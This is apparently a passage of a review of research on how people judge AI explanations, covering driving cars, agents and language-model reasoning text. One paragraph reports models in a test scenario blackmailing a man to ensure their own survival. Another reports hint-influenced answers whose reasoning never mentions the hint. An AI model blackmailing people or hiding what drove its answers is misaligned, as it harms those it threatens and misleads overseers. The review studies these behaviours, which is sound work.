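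The text explanations were persuasive but did not help newcomers tell good suggestions from bad. Among readers with no experience of AI, 77 per cent of those who disagreed with a correct suggestion switched to it, and 73 per cent of those who disagreed with a wrong suggestion switched to it. Readers with experience of AI were better at telling the two apart, and their figures were 51 and 37 per cent. These subgroups are small, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Still, the newcomers resemble the supervisor who accepts nearly every decision after reading fluent rationales.

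### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with useful ones in a chess lesson. Online participants worked through practice puzzles that involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When they made a mistake, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received a placebic explanation ("This move is the most advantageous"), and a third received the recommendation with a useful explanation ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The researchers wrote all the explanations.

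Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help. The score for each puzzle combined accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Each puzzle required two correct moves, so a perfect solution in 30 seconds scored 0.129, which was also the average for people who had received useful explanations. The average was 0.102 after empty explanations, equivalent to a perfect solution in 48 seconds, and 0.110 after no explanation. People who received useful explanations scored significantly higher than those who received empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than those who received none. The comparison covers only 208 of 371 attempts because it excludes many that were unfinished, very slow or full of errors.

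The groups' survey responses did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant or the perceived power of its explanations. The researchers had expected any explanation, even an empty one, to make people more satisfied than no explanation. The paper's abstract still presents this as a general finding, but the results do not support it. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

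During practice, people who received empty explanations did significantly better than people who received none, but this advantage disappeared in the test. A researcher who measured performance only while the explanations were on the screen could have concluded that the empty ones worked.

### Accepting or rejecting a new version of an agent

Ratings also failed to reflect an important difference in an experiment on policy updates. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the system replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants knew that the new policy could be worse, and sometimes it was.

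A control group was told only that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the agents' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the high-contrast board kept the better agent 73 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people who saw the familiar board. Yet satisfaction with the explanations was similar, at 4.90 for the high-contrast board, 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.61 for a random one. People who saw the familiar board even agreed more strongly that the explanations had shown them how their feedback changed the agent. They were probably right, since the familiar board showed the effect of a correction most clearly, though it was poor at showing what else had changed.

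At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or by letting their agent play. People who had seen high-contrast boards delegated most often, although the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with people who had seen random boards. In the high-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not, as one would expect if they were relying on their agents appropriately. Solomon and colleagues found no such difference in the other groups.

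The system found the high-contrast board by using the scoring rule that the researchers had given to participants. Outside an experiment, an agent that learns from corrections usually has no such rule, because it uses the corrections to learn what the user wants.

### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its actionability, which they define as its ability to change what people do. They object that questionnaire answers may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. Their larger complaint is that researchers claim success because of good ratings, without testing the explanation on the task or the people it was meant for.

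They recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose. For debugging an agent, they suggest prediction tests, which can include predicting the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring how much the team achieves and how often its members get in each other's way. Response time can supplement either.

All of these measures have weaknesses. The next action may be easy to guess, and asking people to predict it can't be used to evaluate explanations that mention it. Sub-goals have no agreed definition. Response times are noisy, and a team may do well without using the explanations.

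The findings of Buçinca and colleagues challenge the prediction tests on this list, but not the measures of teamwork. How serious the challenge is depends on who the explanation is for. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot on a footbridge needs to know whether it will stop, so prediction is the real task. For a supervisor who approves or overrules the robot's decisions, prediction is only a proxy, so an experiment should also ask participants to approve or overrule decisions.

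Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a comparison group that receives no explanation, or only a plain description of the agent's next action. Shymanski and colleagues prefer placebic (empty) explanations as the baseline, because they show whether the content of an explanation makes a difference. Their own results support including both. The group with empty explanations scored slightly lower than the group with none, so comparing only with empty explanations would have made the useful ones look more effective than they were.

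Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to use a system they find confusing or tiring, even if it would help them, and the simplest way to find out how they feel is to ask. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest comparing people's confidence with their performance. Someone who is confident but wrong about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation, and identifying such people requires both a rating and a test score.

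## Self-driving cars that people explain and that explain themselves

Most adults know more about how a car should behave at a crossing than about what a medic robot should do in a simulated disaster zone. In one experiment, people wrote explanations of a car's behaviour and others rated the explanations. Those that mentioned the car's purposes tended to score highest. In another, a car explained its own driving, sometimes wrongly. The wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of its driving, even though it drove identically every time. Both experiments relied on ratings, so neither tested whether an explanation helped anyone predict what the car would do.

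### One right turn, explained four ways

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of explanation. In one of the paper's animated scenarios, a car slows at a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right and stops for two pedestrians at a crossing.

| Kind | What it gives | Applied to the car |
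|---|---|---|
| By purpose ("teleological") | A goal, intention or function | It stopped to keep the pedestrians safe |
| By mechanism | The events or conditions that led to the behaviour | It stopped because pedestrians were crossing |
| By counterfactual | A way things could have gone differently | If nobody had been crossing, it would not have stopped |
| Mere description | What happened, in other words | It turned right, stopped and then drove on |

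A description isn't strictly an explanation, but the researchers include it because people often offer one when someone asks them to explain.

To see which kinds people use and like, the researchers asked 54 people to each watch seven of 14 scenarios, shown as short animations from above. Participants knew where the car was going and responded to four prompts, one for each kind of explanation. Half of them read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". Another 382 people then each rated 13 explanations of a single scenario. The dataset, Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions, contains 1,347 explanations. The raters judged the 986 that were not responses to the description prompt.

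Raters judged that 73 per cent of the 986 explanations combined at least two kinds. The researchers also found phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "to let" and "in order to", in 38 per cent of the descriptions, even though nobody had asked for purposes there.

### What the raters liked

The researchers combined ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was into a quality score. Responses to the purpose (β = 0.09) and mechanism (β = 0.10) prompts scored slightly higher than responses to the counterfactual prompt, so asking for purposes worked no better than asking for mechanisms.

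Raters also judged how much each explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. These ratings predicted the quality score better than ratings of how much it addressed other road users, or the road layout and traffic laws, whichever prompt the writer had answered. This is the stronger evidence for explaining the car's actions by their purpose. However, the same people rated both quality and content, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything.

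Mention of purpose was also the best predictor of what the researchers call trust. They measured it with an unusual question, which asked whether the explanation let raters judge when to trust the car and when not to. A high score therefore means that raters believed they could rely on the car appropriately, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

People wrote about purposes as readily for a "self-driving car" as for a "car", and the two sets of explanations received similar quality scores. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people make sense of the system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They add that this may only be a convenient way of talking, as when someone complains that a laptop won't talk to the printer. The finding applies more to people writing explanations than to people reading them,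 because the rating questions called the car self-driving whichever version the writer had seen.

### Why earlier studies favoured counterfactuals

Earlier experiments had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally. The 127 participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, seeing the right answer after each one, and then in 40 new cases without feedback. With each answer, one group saw a counterfactual (for example, that John would have been under the limit with three units of alcohol instead of four), another saw a causal explanation ("because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the decision.

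The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group by 0.76 standard deviations and trusted the app more by 0.88. But its predictions were right 63.6 per cent of the time, not significantly more often than the causal group's 61.4 per cent. The group that saw only the decision was right 59.0 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the counterfactual group.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, also found that people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the AI's decisions no better with them. In a second experiment, people made the decisions themselves, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Gyevnar and colleagues describe this earlier research as showing that counterfactuals also help people predict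 a system better, but neither study found that they helped more than causal explanations.

Gyevnar and colleagues think the preference reversed because a car is more complicated than an app that applies a simple rule. People are more likely to think of a car as having goals, which the usual sort of counterfactual leaves out. For example, "If nobody had been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the cause of the stop. A counterfactual can convey the purpose if it changes the car's action instead, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians."

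This account is plausible, but the experiments also differed in ways that could explain the reversal. The counterfactual prompt in the driving study asked people what changes to the scenario would make the car act differently, but raters judged the responses as explanations of why the car had behaved as it did. One response, that the car could have kept going, "maybe hitting the people walking", received an average rating of 2.13 out of 5.

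The alcohol studies had the opposite bias. Their counterfactuals gave an extra fact, that three units would have been within the limit, while the causal explanations only repeated a number already on the screen. A fair comparison would include the same information about the same system in both kinds of explanation.

### Should a car have purposes because people like them?

Some self-driving systems plan towards explicit goals, so an explanation that gives a purpose can describe what the system was computing. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may contain nothing that corresponds to the goal of protecting pedestrians. In that case, the raters' preference for explanations that give a purpose does not justify inventing one.

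A better reason would be that the purpose predicts what the car will do when circumstances change. In an example from Gyevnar and colleagues, someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed. Similarly, a car that stops in order to protect pedestrians should also stop for people who are nowhere near a crossing. Designers can check this even if they can't find a goal inside the network. The driving study did not check this, and its researchers say they still don't know whether purposes help people predict a car.

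In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) attribute purposes to a car by observing how it drives. They took 830 recordings of city driving, each about 20 seconds long, and reduced every moment to eleven features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. From these they estimated how likely each situation was to lead to each of the others. They also wrote a list of "desires", each defined by a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil it in them. For example, the car fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping when a pedestrian and a crossing are ahead.

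The strength of the car's intention to fulfil desire *d* in situation *s* is then

*I_d*(*s*) = the total probability of all paths from *s* that lead to *d* being fulfilled

The researchers attribute an intention to the car when this value reaches 0.5. They could attribute at least one intention 75.7 per cent of the time, and the car then had a 92.0 per cent probability of fulfilling it. The list therefore fits the recordings well, but that doesn't mean the car's software contained anything like these desires.

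The method can also attribute a false purpose to the car. In one recording, another vehicle cut in and the car braked. When asked why the car would brake, the system answered that braking furthered a lane change to the left, although the expected gain towards that goal was tiny. The car presumably braked to avoid a collision, but that was not on the list of desires. The list did include some unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign. A car that failed to detect a sign could therefore appear to have ignored it on purpose, which would badly mislead someone investigating an accident. Gyevnar and colleagues also worry that a company could describe a crash in terms of what the car wanted and so draw attention away from the car's designers.

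Montese and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on people. When researchers set an agent's goal themselves, they can test objectively whether an explanation helps people identify it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify game-playing agents' goals, such as surviving or eating dots. With the best of four kinds of explanation, 44 people identified at least three goals. Fewer than ten did with each of the other three, one of which consistently led people to the wrong goal.

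### Agents that do have beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that chooses its actions by working through explicit goals, so its purposes don't have to be guessed from outside. Its designers write a tree that sets out each goal, the ways of achieving it and the conditions under which each way is available. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, explains an action by collecting three sorts of facts from this tree:

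- *Desires*: the goals that the action served.
- *Beliefs*: the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives.
- *Valuings*: the agent's preferences among the options that were available.

These explanations are much more faithful than the Frogger rationales, because they come from the structure that the agent uses to choose. They can also be long. Suppose an office agent that wants coffee picks up its own staff card. The full explanation has six parts:

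- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- A staff card is available.
- It has its own card.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing instead of another. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the system removes the facts that don't bear on that choice, leaving only that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it. Unlike a counterfactual, a contrastive explanation doesn't have to describe a change that would have led to a different action.

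Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations in three written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people, who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. For example, when the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive explanation included only the missing mixer.

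People who read contrastive explanations trusted both agents more than people who read full ones did (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). They were also more confident that the agent had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios. They felt they understood the agent better in only one scenario (p = 0.041), and with six tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Winikoff did not measure whether they actually understood it better.

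Neither full nor contrastive explanations increased trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. An apparent mistake in the materials may have contributed to the low trust in the drone. In two scenarios the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation referred to guiding a rescuer. The contrastive explanations left out this reference.

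Shortening an explanation can also remove important information. In one scenario, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station. This is true but omits the low battery, which is a reason both to fly to the station and to charge there. Participants who compared the two versions preferred the full one in this scenario and in one about flipping a pancake. They preferred the contrastive one in two others and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Winikoff recommends letting users say which alternative they have in mind, so that the system answers the question they meant to ask.

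The agents acted sensibly in every scenario, so people who doubted them after reading an explanation were less accurate than those who did not. An experiment with some bad decisions might have found a benefit if the explanations had helped people notice those decisions.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, kept a car's driving the same and changed only the accuracy of its explanations. They showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, such as overtaking a cyclist or avoiding a car that had run a red light. The car announced what it was doing and why, in speech and on a dashboard display. Each person saw nine scenarios three times, with a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

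- *Accurate*: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- *Wrong reason*: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- *Wrong description and reason*: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers excluded three scenarios in which the driving turned out to be imperfect. In the rest, the car drove safely and legally. The table shows the results when the explanations were accurate and the estimated effect of each type of error. All ratings except the wish to take control are out of 10.

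| | Accurate | Effect of wrong reason | Effect of wrong description and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | −1.08 | −1.85 |
| Would rather take control | 63.5% | +12 points | +20 points |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | −3.24 | −4.16 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | −1.46 | −2.29 |

All of these effects were highly significant (p < 0.001). The loss of confidence in the driving surprised the researchers, because people had watched the car drive equally well each time. But it may be reasonable, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may be bad at recognizing objects, and its next mistake might affect how it drives. This inference depends on the same system producing the explanations and steering the car. If a separate program writes the explanations, as in the Frogger work, they may be weak evidence of how safely the car drives,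 whether they are right or wrong.

People also seemed to consider what would have happened if the car had done what it said. When the action it wrongly announced would have caused a crash, confidence in its driving fell by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by 0.46. Comfort also fell, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. The errors did not change people's general trust in self-driving cars, but afterwards people felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions.

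Because the car never drove badly, the experiment could show people relying on it too little but not too much. Every group also received explanations, so the results don't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Molaei (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, found that people understood a self-driving car's decisions better when they could ask questions and read accurate answers than when they only watched it drive.

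### A more realistic ride, with vaguer explanations

Participants in Kaufman's experiment watched short videos online, but Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset for three rides of about four minutes each. Two rides had specific spoken explanations. On the first of these, one of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. The errors included calling a pedestrian a cyclist. On the third ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal such errors, calling every car, bicycle and motorbike a "vehicle". The car drove safely on all three rides.

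On seven-point scales, perceived safety fell from 4.93 with few errors to 3.86 with many, while anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. The explanations led one passenger to supervise the car. This passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road, "to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision".

People felt about as safe (4.89) and about as calm (2.81) with vague explanations as with specific ones that had few errors. A company could therefore keep passengers content by making its explanations vaguer instead of improving how well its cars recognise what is on the road. This might be harmless if the mistakes never affect the driving, as in the simulator, but it would also hide mistakes that do.

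### Why people noticed these errors

In the rescue game, people who read false statements about an agent's strategy showed no sign that they could spot them. Errors in the driving studies were much easier to catch because people could compare the explanations with what they saw on the road. Kaufman and colleagues point out that this takes only basic knowledge of driving, whereas finding an error in a medical diagnosis takes expertise. Celar and Byrne found a similar effect of familiarity. When their AI gave wrong decisions and explanations, people judged explanations about alcohol and driving less helpful than ones about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals.

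The design of the driving experiment also made errors in the explanations easy to notice. Participants saw the same drive three times with only the explanation changed, which never happens to a real passenger. Afterward, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important than the car's driving in deciding whether to rely on the car, but the researchers acknowledge that repeatedly changing the explanations may have drawn attention to their accuracy.

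Most importantly, the errors concerned things people could see. People would have found it much harder to catch an explanation that fits the scene but gives the wrong cause, like the delivery robot's remark about the students on the footbridge.

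## What readers take from a language model's reasoning text

People who read a language model's reasoning text can't see what the model is doing, whereas passengers in the driving studies could look at the road and see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian. The text also differs from the explanations in earlier sections because the model uses it to reach the answer. *State over Tokens* points out that this doesn't make the text a faithful explanation, even when people can read it as a series of logical steps.

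In one experiment, readers could barely tell which sentences in a language model's reasoning text had affected later sentences. In another, reading the reasoning text led people to accept more of a model's right answers but did not much change how many of its wrong answers they accepted.

### Which sentence made the difference?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define a causal step as a sentence whose removal changes a later sentence. They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school arithmetic problems. They then picked a target sentence in the reasoning text, deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target again. If *q* is the problem, *T* is the text before the target and *M* is the sentence the model writes next, the deleted sentence *c* is a causal step when

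*M*(*q*, *T*) ≉ *M*(*q*, *T* without *c*)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Another language model rated how similar the two sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not explain a difference.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose the causal step from four earlier sentences:

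- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about starting with the components

The answer is C, although B looks right because the target repeats a fact from it. When C was deleted, the model's next sentence instead began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no such difference, presumably because the problem, which stayed in the model's input, also gave the length of a sprint.

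Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 of these questions. They were also shown how the target would begin without the causal step. The best scorers earned a bonus. On average, participants got 29 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. People with a scientific background did no better, and neither did those who had seen reasoning text before. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but only 40 per cent of those answers were right.

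The average combines very different results for the two models. People scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. A score below chance suggests that people misread the texts in similar ways. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference between the models may have come from the particular questions.

### What deleting a sentence can show

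Participants went wrong for different reasons. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. The most popular choice was an earlier sentence that gave the fourfold ratio, but deleting it changed nothing because the model had repeated the ratio just before the target. A careful reader might have noticed the repetition. Careful reading would not have revealed the causal step in a problem about discounted glasses, where the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the causal step is the opening "Okay, let's see." Without those three words, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

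Some of the changes were also trivial. In a problem about dance classes, the model originally wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and after the deletion it began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which is the same calculation expressed as a percentage. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the target sentence, so they did not measure whether any deletion changed the final answer.

What readers want from the text determines whether they need to know about these dependencies. Someone checking the sprint problem can multiply 3 by 3 by 60 without knowing what led the model to write each line. Someone asking why a model turned down a loan application needs to know which of its stated reasons would have changed the decision. *Thought Anchors* (2025) comes closer to answering that question by measuring how much each sentence affects the final answer. Sentences about plans or uncertainty had more effect than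 sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. Readers may be inclined to skip a planning sentence such as "Let me break this down" as filler.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) objects to drawing causal conclusions from a single reasoning text, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random and could have written many other texts. If researchers delete an idea to test its effect, the model may also restate it a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. The researchers therefore had models write 100 continuations from each sentence, and repeated the deletions until the idea stayed out of the text.

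Researchers removed lines from the reasoning texts of four models in a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, threatening to expose a man's affair. The texts include lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take for the motive. In all four models, removing such lines had almost no effect on the outcome, while removing lines that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A model could still act on a goal of self-preservation without writing it down, but these lines are weak evidence that it acted on one.

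Something can also influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 reasoning texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then removed the hint and had the model continue from parts of each text. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. Readers might therefore not find a single sentence where the reasoning went wrong.

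No single test settles how faithful a reasoning text is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment that trained three language models to do better on particular tests of faithfulness. Improvement on a test that alters the input or the reasoning text, as Levy and colleagues' does, usually did not carry over to other tests of that kind. Levy and colleagues' result is good evidence that people cannot tell from a reasoning text how one sentence led to another. They did not test whether the text is useful for other purposes, such as predicting the model's answer to a new question.

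### Judging answers that readers could not check

Most people who read reasoning text want to know whether to believe the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning text helps them decide. The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about such a question but usually could not solve the question themselves.

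Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, of which four were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

- *Answer only.*
- *Reasoning text*: everything R1 wrote before its answer.
- *Summary*: a short version of that text by a second model, similar to what the big companies' chatbots display.
- *One-sided explanation*: a third model's argument that the answer was right.
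- *Both sides*: the third model's arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 41.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
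| Summary | 43.6% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Both sides | 40.9% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. By their own definition, however, every kind of explanation reduced false trust, and people who saw only the answer did worst. They acknowledge the answer-only group's score in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subject matter.

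Under this definition, a group can accept more wrong answers and still have a lower rate of false trust, because the rate also depends on how many right answers the group accepts. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the answer-only group would accept about 61 right and 53 wrong, so 46 per cent of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The group with one-sided explanations would accept about 75 right and 58 wrong, or 44 per cent wrong.

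The share of wrong answers accepted is a more direct measure of overreliance. It follows from two other columns of the table. Since half of the answers were right, the share of correct judgements is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which gives

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × correct judgements

For the answer-only group, this share is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53 per cent. The shares reported directly in the paper differ slightly: 54.2 per cent for the answer alone, 58.0 per cent for the one-sided explanation and 46.9 per cent for both sides.

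On this measure, one-sided explanations increased overreliance and two-sided ones reduced it. The evidence against reasoning text is weaker. In the paper's direct figures, people who read it accepted 54.0 per cent of wrong answers, almost the same share as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more of the right ones. Palod and colleagues call reasoning text persuasive but not informative, yet its readers made as many correct judgements as people who read two-sided explanations. The two groups made different mistakes, and two-sided explanations would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

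Some of the arguments against an answer were weak. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution, without finding any in the solution. A reader could reasonably take such a weak objection as a sign that the answer is right. The experiment did not establish whether people reasoned this way or simply became more cautious when they saw any objection.

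### Helpful explanations from the wrong source

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations and 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations, after the researchers gave it each question with R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct. Like viewers of the Frogger agent, people preferred a fluent account with little connection to the decision.

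Raw reasoning text is also hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's reasoning text as less interpretable, more mentally demanding and more frustrating than summaries of it, post-hoc explanations or correct solutions generated by an algorithm.

When people found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they did not, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 67 per cent of the time. Participants rated the text's helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer. The figures therefore do not establish that helpful-seeming text misleads people.

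### What 25 people per group can support

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points. The margin is probably wider, because each person made several judgements and four of the eight questions each person saw were the same for everyone. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could therefore be due to chance, as could the 7-point gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone.

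The clearest difference is that people who read the reasoning text accepted right answers 15 points more often, but this is modest evidence given how many comparisons are possible. A study of this size can reliably detect effects of about 20 points. The results justify testing two-sided explanations on more people, but not ranking the five displays.

Results for the smaller subgroups are even less reliable. Among people who said they might solve a question given more time, those who saw both sides judged 64 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the solution, those who saw both sides did worse, at 62 per cent compared with 80 per cent. Objections may unsettle people who are already right, but these subgroups are too small to show it.

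A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire invented candidates, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. For the second half of the task, participants also received a rating of each candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3 per cent of these cases. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3 per cent and longer reasoning to 81.7 per cent.

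The personality rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with the longer version. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge. Part of the difference may instead be due to reasoning having slightly improved people's decisions in the first half, leaving them less to gain. The rise in agreement is harder to dismiss, since people knew that the AI lacked important information. A study with 25 people per group would almost certainly have missed a 4-point effect.

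### The errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in an AI's reasoning to see which ones people would catch. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, read the AI's reasoning and verdict, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of texts with a contradiction and 66 per cent with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the texts that had none.

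Missing steps are hard to notice because they leave no error in the text. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning text omitted the professor's hint, and a reader who had only that text would have had little chance of guessing it.

Trust in the AI correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82). Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a system because they agree with it, even when its reasoning is flawed. But average trust also fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.33 for contradictory reasoning, so people did trust the AI less when they could see flaws. Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", made them less likely to report an error but did not change their trust. These detection rates may be higher than in ordinary reading, because the researchers asked people directly whether there was an error.

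### Chatbots that show their thinking

Some chatbots display a few lines of "thinking" about their aims while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied how such lines affect people's impressions. In the study, 234 people described a bad habit and a difficult feeling to a chatbot, which gave a short suggestion for each. Before receiving a suggestion, two of the three groups saw a statement of the chatbot's aims for five seconds. The statement promised empathy in one group and expert guidance in the other. The chatbot followed the same instructions to generate suggestions in all three groups.

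People who read the empathetic statement rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 35 for people who saw no thinking. The expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither statement significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again.

The comments show how much people read into a sentence or two. One participant said the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human". Another took a promise about the advice as evidence of where it came from, saying the thinking had affirmed that the chatbot's information came from "what it considered reliable sources". The researchers had instructed a language model to write a statement emphasising reliable knowledge, and nothing in the procedure gave the chatbot any sources.

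Some people, however, found the empathy in the displayed thinking fake or patronising, and the display led others to expect more than the short suggestion that followed. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Many comments were about the wait, which people took as a sign of effort. The group without visible thinking had no five-second panel, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the pause.

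### When people have the evidence too

Palod and colleagues chose questions that people could not check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's verdicts on whether claims from fact-checking websites were true, along with the documents it based them on. The AI stated how certain it was, and in some conditions it explained either its verdict or its uncertainty. The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

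The researchers first asked five people to think aloud as they worked through six claims each. The first three mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they could settle the claim without them. The researchers then changed the task from judging whether the claim was true to choosing between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The last two participants paid more attention to the AI. Five people are enough to reveal a problem with a design, but too few to estimate how often readers ignore explanations.

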